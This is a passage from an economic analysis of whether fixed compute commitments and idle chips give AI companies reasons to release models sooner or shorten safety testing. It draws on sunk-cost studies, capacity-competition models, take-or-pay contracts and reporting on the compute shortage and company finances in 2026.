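Managers might also want to use the chips fully simply because the company has paid for them. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found that people are more likely to continue with something after spending money on it, and argued that this is because people don't want to appear wasteful. In one experiment, they sold season tickets for a university theatre at $15, $13 or $8, choosing the price at random. In the first half of the season, people who had paid the full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the two discounted groups used about 3.3. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly.

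In another of their experiments, which is closer to a business decision, students imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane when a rival brought out a better one. When the company had already spent 90% of a $10 million budget, 41 of 48 students chose to spend the remaining $1 million. When it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 wanted to spend $1 million on the same idea.

More recent experiments give weaker results. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, point out that theatregoers may have taken the higher price as a sign of better plays. They avoided this problem in an online study of 1,806 people, who paid between $0.50 and $2.50 to take part in a counting task. Paying $2 more kept people at the task only about 1.1 minutes longer, compared with an average of about 14 minutes. In a second study, of 11,328 YouTube videos,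 making people wait longer to skip an advertisement had no significant overall effect on how long they watched. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, also found no standard sunk-cost bias when people decided whether to put more money into a project.

The sunk-cost bias can also work in the opposite direction. *Mnemonomics*, a journal article on sunk costs and memory, reports an experiment in which people were less eager to complete a project when they had already spent more on it. When the experimenters made earlier information harder to remember, people were more eager to complete a project if they had spent more on it.

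Companies that count sunk costs often do so when setting prices. *Market forces meet behavioral biases* (Al-Najjar, Baliga and Besanko, 2008) cites surveys in which about 70% of American companies based prices on their full costs, including fixed and sunk ones. It also describes an experiment in which sellers who had paid a fee to enter a market charged markups 30% higher than sellers who had paid nothing. An AI company that did the same would raise its prices to recover the compute bill and probably lose some customers, which could leave more of its chips idle.

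In their model, this habit can last when competitors sell somewhat different products, because it raises everyone's prices and profits. It disappears when the products are identical or when one company has a monopoly. AI models differ enough for the habit to last. It is hard to know whether a sunk-cost bias would make a release earlier or later, and none of these experiments involved AI executives.

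### What capacity does to competition

Some economic theories of competition imply that a company may not want to fill all its capacity. In *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, Spence (1977) argued that established companies can keep newcomers out by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable. They don't need to use all of it unless a newcomer arrives. The capacity deters newcomers partly because the companies can't easily undo the investment.

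The weakness in Spence's argument is that once a newcomer has arrived, the established company might earn more by sharing the market than by flooding it, which would make its threat empty. Dixit's working paper *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979), published as a journal article in 1980, studied how an established company can influence a newcomer's expectations of what will happen after it enters. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain that Spence's idle capacity depended on such an empty threat.

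In Dixit's model, capacity makes the threat believable by lowering the cost of further sales. If the invented company still had to rent its compute, it would serve an extra customer only for more than $8 million a unit. Once it has paid for the compute, it gains from any price above the running cost. It will therefore compete harder, and a newcomer can predict this. The same effect raised the cost of waiting from $120 million to $360 million.

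Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are firm enough that they could affect when it releases products, but its agreements with SpaceX are too easy to cancel to have that effect. SpaceX's renting chips to Anthropic fits badly with the idea that companies build data centres to keep competitors out.

Other assumptions in Dixit's model fit AI companies less well. Lecture slides on his article, which share its title, *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, list several, including that capacity can be built without delay, that there is only one round of decisions and that profits are constant. AI companies may wait years for a data centre, release new models every few months and see their revenue change quickly.

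A newcomer can also commit to so much capacity that an established company leaves the market, as Ramey describes in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*. This requires the established company to have fixed costs that it can avoid by leaving. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly drive out Google this way, because Google can pay for its AI work with advertising profits, but a smaller competitor might give up.

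*Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) studies two identical companies that first build capacity and then set prices. If the companies could set prices first and then produce whatever customers ordered, each would undercut the other until the price fell to cost. Because they must build first, both limit their capacity, and the price stays above cost.

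With suitable numbers, their model gives the invented company's price and capacity. Suppose two such companies compete, compute costs $8 million a unit, and the price per unit is $20 million minus $40,000 for every unit the two companies sell in total. Each company then builds 100 units and sells them all at $12 million each, so neither has idle chips.

If one of the companies had mistakenly committed to 200 units, it would still sell them all, but the price would fall to $8 million per unit. Its revenue would rise from $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, which only just covers its bill. If it had committed to 250 units, it would still sell only 200, because selling the other 50 would lower the price of every unit too much to be worthwhile. Its expected revenue would therefore still be $1.6 billion. So a company can do better by leaving some of its compute idle, even if that compute is already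 paid for.

A new model might attract customers without a price cut, so the first example could keep the price at $12 million. Expanding access to an existing model is more likely to run into this limit, unless the company can keep high-paying customers from switching to the cheaper offer.

Kreps and Scheinkman did not intend their model to describe a real industry, and they wrote that reality probably has more than two stages. The two companies in the model sell interchangeable products and know exactly how much customers will buy at each price. Like them, AI companies build capacity in advance, but their products differ and they sign contracts without knowing what demand will be. That uncertainty makes it much easier for them to end up with too much compute.

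### Why suppliers ask for take-or-pay

Economists have studied take-or-pay terms mostly in the natural gas industry, where pipeline companies bought gas from producers under long contracts. *Take or Pay Provisions in Producer Gas Sales Contracts*, a legal guide, describes such a term as "an evil best avoided" from the pipeline's point of view. A pipeline accepted it only when it had no other way to secure gas. AI companies have made a similar trade to get scarce chips and electricity. Hubbard and Weiner found in *Regulation and long-term contracting in US natural gas markets* that such terms are likely in uncertain markets, with or without government regulation.

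*Efficient adaptation in long-term contracts* (Masten and Crocker, 1985) argues that a take-or-pay term can give the buyer the right incentive when deciding when to accept delivery. The best percentage to charge for untaken gas depends on the deal. *Minimum Bill Contracts* (Masten, 1988) likewise argues that minimum payments help buyers and sellers adapt when demand is uncertain.

If a buyer has agreed to pay $8 million for a unit of compute that the supplier could rent to someone else for $6 million, the supplier loses $2 million when the buyer doesn't need it. A fair charge for leaving the unit unused is therefore 25% of the price. With that charge, the buyer will use the unit only if it is worth more than $6 million to them, and otherwise the other customer gets it. With a 100% charge, the buyer has a reason to use it for anything worth more than the running cost, even if someone else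 needs it more.

A full charge makes sense if the supplier has no other customer. It also does little harm if the buyer can rent out the chips. It does the most harm when the buyer has no right to resell, because the buyer is likely to use the chips for work of little value.

Compute differs from gas in two ways. An unused hour of chip time is lost, while gas that a pipeline leaves in the ground is still there next year. This increases the pressure to find a use for compute quickly. But spare compute should be easier to rent out, because a data centre can serve customers almost anywhere over the internet, while a gas well can usually reach few pipelines. That should reduce the charge a supplier needs, though AI suppliers may still insist on full payment to satisfy their lenders.

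### Adding a testing period

These models describe how much companies borrow, build, produce or charge, but none includes a period of testing before release. Applying them to AI safety requires adding assumptions about what extra testing achieves, who would bear the losses from a failure, and how much compute the tests use.

Suppose a serious failure after release would cost the invented company $6 billion in lost customers, repairs and legal claims. A month of testing is worthwhile for the company if the reduction in the chance of failure, multiplied by $6 billion, exceeds the cost of waiting. With 30 idle units, testing must cut the chance by more than 6 percentage points to justify a delay costing $360 million. With all units sold, it must cut the chance by more than 0.6 points. The first weeks of testing probably find the most obvious problems, so a company with idle chips would be most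 tempted to drop the later weeks.

A company that has little to lose will test even less. A company worth only $2 billion can't lose $6 billion, so testing would have to cut the chance of failure by 18 percentage points to make the same delay worthwhile for its owners. If the failure would also do $30 billion of harm to other people, a cut of 1 point would justify the delay for society as a whole. The company would take that harm into account only if courts, regulators or customers made it pay.

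Tests also need chips. Using five units for the month costs nothing extra if those units would otherwise be idle. If customers would have paid for all 100 units, the tests cost $60 million in lost sales, more than the $36 million lost by waiting. A company with idle chips therefore has a reason to run more tests at once and finish sooner. Extra chips can speed up automated tests, but they can't do much to speed up a review by outside experts who need several weeks to examine a model. A company could also start testing before training ends, so that some of the testing causes no delay.

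## Whether computing power stands idle, and what else it can be used for

A fixed compute bill gives a company a reason to release sooner mainly when it has no better use for some of its chips. In 2026 the companies with the largest commitments mostly had too few chips. Anthropic paid extra to get more. OpenAI was short of compute in the spring, but its revenue stopped growing in the autumn, which may have left it with some spare chips. SpaceX had spare chips, which it leased to a competitor.

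### Unsold, unused and inefficient chips

People call chips idle in three situations. The first is when a chip is unsold, meaning its owner has no customer for it and no work of its own to run on it. This happens when a data centre opens before enough customers have signed up, and the owner bears the loss.

A chip is sold but unused if a customer pays for it and runs nothing on it. The owner still gets paid, so the customer bears the loss. An AI company with a take-or-pay contract and too few users would be in the customer's position. This case matters most for the claim that computing commitments push AI companies to release products faster and more widely.

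A chip runs inefficiently if it has a job but does far less arithmetic than it could, for example because it is waiting for data from other chips. Better software helps with this, but releasing a product doesn't. Raising utilisation in a training run from 30% to 40% gets a third more work out of the same machines. A company can therefore gain spare capacity without buying more chips, even during a shortage.

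Some idle time is also hard to avoid. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who studies compute, told Scientific American that use of AI models peaks when people are awake, while training runs continuously. If a company has 80 units of compute to serve customers at the busiest hour, and they need only 40 at the quietest, it has 40 units free every night. A popular new model would use some of them, but it would also raise the daytime peak, so the company would need more chips. Research jobs that can wait until the evening are a better use of the free units.

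### The claim that 95% of GPUs sit idle

The figure in the headline of TechRadar's opinion piece comes from the cost-cutting firm Cast AI and is about chips that ordinary businesses have paid for but don't use.

If "95% idle" means an average utilisation of 5%, it could describe very different situations. Every GPU might work for 72 minutes a day because businesses keep chips ready for occasional jobs. Or one in twenty might work around the clock while the others do nothing, in which case businesses could give most of the chips back. The figure may also be unrepresentative, since the companies whose clusters Cast AI can inspect may be the ones that already suspect waste.

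Such waste could still affect OpenAI and Anthropic indirectly. If ordinary businesses do leave most of their GPUs unused, they could return many of them to the cloud companies, which would ease a shortage without new data centres.

### The shortage of 2026

In the spring, most signs of shortage were visible to users. Anthropic tightened its usage limits and OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator. The engineer Alderson wrote at the time that Anthropic's services were running at "one nine" of reliability, meaning they worked less than 99% of the time, or failed for more than seven hours a month. Some of these failures may have come from hurried software changes rather than a lack of chips, since Anthropic was rapidly expanding its systems and launching new models on them.

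OpenAI was affected too. Thibault Sottiaux, who led its coding assistant Codex, wrote that demand for AI was outstripping supply. Alderson writes that when Anthropic limits use of its coding tool, some users switch to Codex and add to the load on OpenAI, so a shortage at one company can spread to another.

The companies had already signed very large contracts by then, but many of the chips hadn't arrived. Alderson attributes part of the delay to Nvidia's GB200 chips, which need liquid cooling. Few builders had installed liquid cooling on such a scale, and there weren't enough skilled workers or plumbing parts. A company can have enormous commitments and still be short of computing power, because most of the commitments are for capacity that doesn't exist yet.

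By the third quarter, the shortage was visible in the premium Anthropic paid for its $5.0 billion of short-term compute. If many chips had been unsold, their owners would normally have offered short-term deals at a discount, as hotels do with empty rooms.

Anthropic has not published the premium it paid for short-term compute, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. In the second quarter, it spent 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue. At that rate, it would have spent about $8.2 billion in the third quarter, but it spent $9.9 billion, or 58 cents per dollar. If higher prices explain the whole $1.7 billion difference, the short-term compute cost about 50% more than long-term compute would have. The true premium could be lower, because Anthropic may have used more compute for research. It could also be higher, because Anthropic became more efficient over the same months, according to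 the passage that Cape Fear Advisors quotes.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus also states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. A company about to sell shares has a reason to write this, since it suggests that customers are waiting. Anthropic's spending is more convincing evidence, because a company with idle chips would be unlikely to pay a premium for billions of dollars' worth more.

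### OpenAI's revenue stall

The best evidence that a leading AI company may have idle computing power concerns OpenAI. In early December 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had ended November with run-rate revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations.

Other outlets soon carried the story, but they add little independent support. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) both took their figures from the Journal. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) provides separate reporting for the start of the period, having already given a figure of $50 billion on October 8.

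The reported shortfall is also consistent with OpenAI's earlier revenue forecast. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, press reports in October said that OpenAI expected its run-rate revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. A steady rise from $50 billion at the end of September would have brought it to about $63 billion by the end of November, and the reported figure is 21% below that.

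Run-rate revenue is an imprecise measure. Landymore explains that OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of what customers will spend on usage over a year, but OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation. A flat run rate also doesn't mean quarterly revenue has stopped growing. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. Huxiu's comparison with Anthropic implies about $10 billion in the third. If the run rate stayed at $50 billion, OpenAI would take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third.

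The Journal's sources put much of the blame on GPT-6.2, which disappointed early testers. But OpenAI released that model on November 17, after revenue had already been flat for seven weeks. Competition is a better explanation for those weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only 19 days after OpenAI's popular GPT-6 Astra, and in mid-October Google launched a Gemini model at a fifth of Astra's price.

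Weak revenue does not prove that OpenAI had idle chips. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT can use it twice as much without paying more, so OpenAI's computers can get busier while its income stays the same. Price cuts have a similar effect, because OpenAI then does more computing for each dollar it earns.

Even if customers used less than OpenAI had planned, the surplus might be small. Gan cites an estimate that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. If the other half served users, and they used 20% less than OpenAI expected, about a tenth of its compute would have been left over. OpenAI's researchers could probably have used that much.

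On December 2, OpenAI reversed a decision to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding product that Elon Musk now owns and has renamed Grok Build. This is one small sign that OpenAI had room for more customers, because a company with no spare chips would gain less from taking back a large customer. But OpenAI also wanted the revenue, and it could have made room by cutting back something else.

The stall seems to have increased the pressure to earn money. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees that until the company goes public, its main measure of success will be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. That measure favours work that brings in money soon. OpenAI had also cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and raised only about $11 billion by November 6.

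Investors' doubts can create this pressure even if every chip is busy, but OpenAI doesn't yet seem to be short of cash. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. At that pace, the money would last about three years if all of it were available to spend.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

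A company with spare chips can use them for work other than serving customers. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to different kinds of chips from different cloud companies, and Forlini reports that this took years of investment. If customers need fewer chips one month, Anthropic can give more to its researchers.

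One published account of this split contains an error. Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026, $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development, add up to $12.1 billion. But Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense for those six months was only $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The quarterly figures confirm that the larger sum is too high:

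| 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72 cents |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48 cents |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58 cents |

The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. If the $12.1 billion is right, Anthropic would have had to spend $6.5 billion on compute in the first quarter, more than in the second, when it had far more customers. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development budget, including salaries.

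The $2.4 billion fits the filing. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27% of its $8.945 billion compute spending in the first half of 2026, or $2.4 billion, went to serving paying customers. That leaves about $6.5 billion for everything else, including free users, Anthropic's own use of its models, research and training. The ratio is therefore closer to three to one than four to one.

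How companies split compute between serving customers and research and development changes a lot from year to year. In 2025, up to 38% of Anthropic's compute spending went on paying customers. At OpenAI, research and development fell from about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to estimates that Gan cites. A shift this large suggests that managers choose how to divide the chips, and that the chips can usually do either kind of work.

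Gan draws the stronger conclusion that Anthropic must value an extra unit of compute for research above the revenue it would earn from customers, because Anthropic limits customers' usage while keeping most of its compute for other purposes. If so, Anthropic is far from having to invent products to keep its chips busy. But the usage limits that drew complaints applied to subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee, and letting them use more would have earned Anthropic little in the short run. Limits on businesses that pay for each use would be better evidence for Gan's point.

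The chips are also less interchangeable than the phrase "fungible pool" suggests. Anthropic warns in the same prospectus that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits those needs poorly. For example, a data centre built for training may not work well for serving customers.

### How much research can absorb

If Anthropic lost half of its paid usage, that would free at most 13.5% of its compute, based on figures for the first half of 2026. Its other activities would have to grow by about 18% to use all of that compute. Anthropic's total compute spending grew by 77% in the third quarter, so it has some experience putting new chips to use.

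The extra research would be worth less per chip than the research Anthropic already does, because researchers run the most promising experiments first. In his model, Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so 18% more compute makes research about 9% faster. No one has measured this relationship at Anthropic, but it illustrates why extra chips can remain useful even when each one adds less.

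AI agents have made it much easier for researchers to use a lot of compute. Huxiu reports figures that OpenAI published in November about its own staff. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. The actual cost to OpenAI is probably lower, but another month of similar growth could use a good deal of idle computing power.

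Anthropic also plans to rely more on AI for its research. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A company with that plan could use almost any number of chips.

Spare compute could also go to safety research. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute goes to safety, although Gan notes that this estimate comes from one week of best-effort labels. If paying customers halved their usage, they would free roughly three times as much compute as safety research uses.

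Companies can also use idle chips for research, which weakens the premise that only products can fill them. But research earns nothing right away, so a company that moves chips from customers to researchers still has to find the money for its compute bill. The extra research may also help it finish its next model sooner, so surplus compute could lead to more frequent releases even if the company never rushes out a product to fill its chips.

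### SpaceX leases its chips to a rival

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent some of the capacity of its Colossus data centres, which xAI built, to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with SpaceX's own chatbot, Grok. SpaceX could instead have used the spare chips to offer Grok to more people or to allow more free use of it.

Willison (2026) reproduces the terms from SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or roughly $45 billion over three years. The fee would be lower in May and June 2026, while the capacity was coming into service. SpaceX kept some of the compute to train its next model, Grok 5.

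The two companies then expanded the deal several times, to about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing power is delivered. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion a month on all its compute.

SpaceX has come to depend on this income. Its accounts list a "Customer B" that paid it $5,028 million in the third quarter, or 34.5% of its revenue. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the payment nearly matches the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute that quarter, although neither company has confirmed the connection. If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic was already paying SpaceX an average of about $1.7 billion a month.

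The lease does not prove that the chips were idle before May. SpaceX may have moved some of them from its work on Grok because Anthropic was willing to pay more than Grok could earn. Either way, SpaceX chose to rent the chips to a competitor rather than use them to offer its own product more widely, which is strong evidence against the idea that spare capacity has to go into the owner's products. A company that can rent out its chips gives up that income when it uses them to serve free users.

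A lease can also make it much cheaper to hold back a model. The invented company with 30 idle units loses $360 million if it delays its new model by a month, because it could have earned $12 million from each unit. If it could rent out the units for that month at $9 million each, it would lose only $90 million. In practice, it might have to rent them out for longer. If it had to give 90 days' notice to end the lease, as SpaceX does, it could have a finished model and no chips to run it on, so the lease might delay the release.

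SpaceX was under less pressure to promote Grok, but the result was different for the industry as a whole because the chips went to Anthropic. Anthropic was turning customers away and used its compute for customers as well as research, so it could offer more access to Claude.

### Waiting to order the chips

A company can also avoid a surplus by ordering chips later. Anthropic does this under Anthropic Direct, its programme for leasing chips in dedicated data centres. It secures the site early but doesn't commit to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Land and power take longest to obtain, so securing the site early keeps Anthropic's place in the queue for them. An empty site still costs money, but chips are usually the largest cost of an AI data centre.

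This doesn't help with chips that Anthropic has already ordered, such as those in its leases with Broadcom. The SpaceX agreements make it less likely that those chips will sit idle. Anthropic has written that it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term compute as its own sites open, so Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first. If demand fell short in 2027, Anthropic could give up as much as $3.1 billion of compute a month before it had to leave any long-term chips idle.

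SpaceX would then have to find another tenant quickly for the surplus chips or use them for Grok, and it would have lost perhaps a third of its revenue. The pressure to keep chips busy with products could therefore be strongest at a company that has made no large commitment to buy cloud compute.

### When nobody wants to rent

A company can lease out the chips it holds only if it is allowed to and someone else wants them. SpaceX controls its own data centres, so it could choose whom to lease to. A company that buys cloud service may not have the right to resell it. Even if it does, a competitor might hesitate to run secret models on machines that a rival manages, although Anthropic was willing to use SpaceX's.

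Whether surplus compute stands idle also depends on why there is a surplus. If an AI company has spare compute because it lost customers to a competitor, the competitor needs more compute and can rent it. This seems to have happened in the autumn of 2026. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, while OpenAI's stayed flat. If OpenAI had surplus chips at the time, it could have rented them to Anthropic, which was buying short-term compute at high prices. OpenAI might not have wanted to help Anthropic, but SpaceX had already rented compute to a rival.

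A fall in demand for AI as a whole would be much harder to deal with. Every developer would have spare chips at the same time, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for most of the large compute contracts, could hardly help each other by renting them. If the invented company could then rent out its 30 idle units for only $3 million each, waiting a month would cost $270 million. If it couldn't rent them out at all, the cost would return to $360 million.

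Loans could make the surplus worse. Epoch AI describes a company, AI XPV Platform, set up to finance some of the Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases. It borrows money, buys racks of the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, repaying the debt from the rent. The racks are collateral, so if Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would need to find a new tenant just as one of the largest in the market had run out of money. Broadcom guarantees much of the debt, which protects lenders but doesn't create demand for the chips.

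Investors seem to take this danger seriously. On the Friday when the news about OpenAI's revenue spread, shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 12%, according to Forlini. Huxiu cites a Reuters report from the same day that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had reached a record. Both companies have built data centres for OpenAI and would need other customers if it used less computing power.

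At the end of 2026, a general surplus of computing power did not look close. That spring, Alderson expected shortages to last another 18 to 24 months, until late 2027 or early 2028. Chip factories also limit how quickly a surplus can build up. Heim explained that TSMC, the company that makes most advanced AI chips, can't risk building a factory that might run at less than about 80% of capacity, so it expands more slowly than AI companies would like. But orders placed during a shortage arrive years later, and much of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered is due in 2027 or after.

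If a surplus did come, lower prices would bring many of the chips back into use. Gan cites estimates that a 10% cut in the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, increases their use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. If that held for larger cuts, halving the price would roughly double the amount of computing that customers buy, but they would spend only a little more. An AI company could therefore keep its chips in use by cutting prices and still not earn enough to pay for them. Its own researchers could use some of the chips for little more than the cost of electricity, but that wouldn't bring in any money.

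## Free tiers, cheap plans, advertising and built-in assistants

AI companies give away a lot of computing and sell more of it cheaply. Competition for users and the need for income explain why they wanted to do this better than spare chips do. A company with spare chips could put them to use by letting more people use its existing models, but in 2025 and 2026 capacity mostly determined how much companies could offer.

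These explanations predict different behaviour. If companies offer free access because they have spare capacity, they should loosen usage limits when new chips arrive and tighten them when chips are short. If they offer it to win users from rivals, free access should keep growing even while chips are scarce and every user costs money. If their main concern is paying for compute, they should look for paying customers and advertisers instead of adding free users.

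Usage limits are imperfect evidence of a computing shortage, because a company with spare capacity would still limit its free users to get more of them to subscribe. Limits that tighten only at busy hours are better evidence, since a company has little other reason to impose them.

### What each offer costs and earns

A free tier usually comes with a cap on messages and a cheaper model for most questions. Heim told Scientific American that ChatGPT's default setting, for example, picks a model for each question so that a question about the weather uses less computing than a hard problem.

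Serving a ChatGPT user cost roughly $5.60 in 2025. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's compute use that year at more than $9 billion, and the estimates that Gan cites suggest that about half of it served users. The $5.60 is that half, about $4.5 billion, divided by the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Free users probably cost less than this average, because they have tighter limits and because part of the $4.5 billion went to serving businesses.

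Burch (2026), in *Artificial Influence*, divided OpenAI's $13.5 billion loss among its free users and got a higher figure, $17 per user a year. That loss covered only six months, so the same method would give about $34 for a full year. But this method attributes all of OpenAI's losses to free users, including losses from research.

Cheap plans bring in some money from people who won't pay the full price. OpenAI first tried ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, about $4.50 (Willison, 2026). By January 2026 it had launched the plan in 171 countries, and it then added the United States at $8 a month (OpenAI, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). Go subscribers can send more messages and create more images than free users, so they use more compute. But the US price comes to $96 a year, far more than the average user cost OpenAI in 2025.

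A flat monthly price without limits on usage is risky for the provider. Heim points out that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. According to ITPro's *OpenAI has a bold plan to pay for its $1 trillion spending*, Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money even on its $200 Pro plan because subscribers used it so much.

Some people get a paid plan free for a limited time through their phone company or university. The phone company may pay the AI company a fee, usually below the full price. Many customers never activate the plan, but those who do can use it as much as paying subscribers can. Compute use therefore rises well before income does. The AI company hopes that some people will pay when the offer ends.

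Developers and many businesses pay by the token instead. A cut in the token price applies to all of them, including those who would have paid the old price. The invented company with 30 of its 100 units idle earns $840 million a month from the other 70. Filling the idle units by lowering the price for everyone would raise its revenue only if the cut was smaller than 30%. A free tier or a cheap plan can use idle units without lowering the price for everyone, provided its limits are tight enough to keep customers who pay more from switching to it.

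Companies can also build an assistant into a product that people already use. When Google adds AI answers to search results, people use its models without signing up for anything. Compute use can rise quickly, though the company can limit it by using a small model or showing the answers for only some searches. The income is indirect and may come from advertising, customers who stay longer or a higher subscription price. For example, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its consumer Office subscriptions in January 2025 and raised the US price by $3 a month.

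Advertising earns money from users who don't pay. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $2 billion a year before the 2026 holiday season (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). ChatGPT then had about 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom about 100 million paid (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). The ads were therefore earning about $1.80 a year for each user who didn't pay.

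Suppose the invented company's free users also cost $5.60 a year in compute and brought in $1.80 from ads. A unit of compute that costs $8 million a month would bring in about $2.6 million from ads, slightly more than the $2 million it costs to run an idle unit but much less than the $12 million paying customers would bring in. The company would gain by serving free users on idle chips, but it would lose money if they took up chips it could otherwise use for paying customers, unless enough of them later subscribed.

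### Anthropic's limits during and after the shortage

In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users were reaching their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools, including the agent software OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, it had lowered a default setting for how Claude thinks. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Anthropic was rationing access to avoid overwhelming its servers.

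Anthropic loosened its usage limits on May 6, the day it announced its deal with SpaceX. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it credited the change to this and other recent compute deals. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) describes a promotion for its coding tool that began a week later. In August, Anthropic announced what would replace the promotion. The software developer Reece (2026) quotes that statement in full.

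| Date in 2026 | Change for paying subscribers | Weekly limit in Claude Code (standard = 100) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | Limits run out faster at peak hours | 100 | To protect servers, according to Morningstar |
| May 6 | Five-hour limits double and the peak-hour reduction ends | 100 | New compute, according to Anthropic |
| May 13 | Temporary 50% rise in weekly limits | 150 | None given |
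| September 14 | Permanent 25% rise replaces the temporary one | 125 | None given |

The changes in March and May are what the capacity explanation predicts, but Anthropic bought compute to meet customer demand rather than seeking customers to use excess compute. The SpaceX deal gave it access to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month, and Anthropic raised usage limits without waiting to see whether any of them stood idle. Amodei said on stage that the purpose of the deal was to raise subscribers' limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

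In May, Anthropic raised the five-hour limits for paid plans and the limits for developers who pay by the token, but changed nothing for free users. The promotion explicitly excluded free plans. If Anthropic had wanted to keep its new chips in use, opening them to free users would have been one of the quickest ways to do it.

The September change is harder to explain by capacity alone, because Anthropic cut weekly limits by 17% from their summer level while spending much more on compute than in the spring. Demand probably grew even faster, so each subscriber's share of the chips shrank. Anthropic may also have wanted heavy users to move to more expensive plans.

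At the end of October, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan but kept their weekly allowance the same, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Letting subscribers use their weekly allowance all at once is easier when there is spare computing capacity at busy hours, but it also rewards the customers who pay most.

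### OpenAI doubles its limits and closes Sora

When Anthropic restricted peak-hour use in the spring, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Both companies were short of compute. OpenAI had more chips, as Heim told Scientific American, so it could more easily supply the extra use, but the timing suggests that it wanted to attract Anthropic's frustrated customers. Amodei had indicated that he would rather lose customers temporarily than buy too much compute.

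OpenAI also began closing Sora that spring. Scientific American mentions the closure alongside the growth of Codex, which had reached four million developers a week, but quotes no explanation from OpenAI.

Generating video takes a lot of computing, so a company with idle chips would have had good reason to keep Sora open. The closure makes more sense if OpenAI needed the chips elsewhere. But the closure doesn't show whether OpenAI was worried about a chip shortage or about income, because either would be a reason to move chips to customers who pay more. Sora may also have been losing users, in which case OpenAI might have closed it even with chips to spare.

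### Free subscriptions in India

India is the clearest case of companies giving away paid plans. In July 2025, the phone company Airtel announced that its roughly 360 million customers could get a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search engine. On October 30, Google and Jio, a rival of Airtel, announced 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan for eligible Jio customers. OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go to people in India who signed up from November 4.

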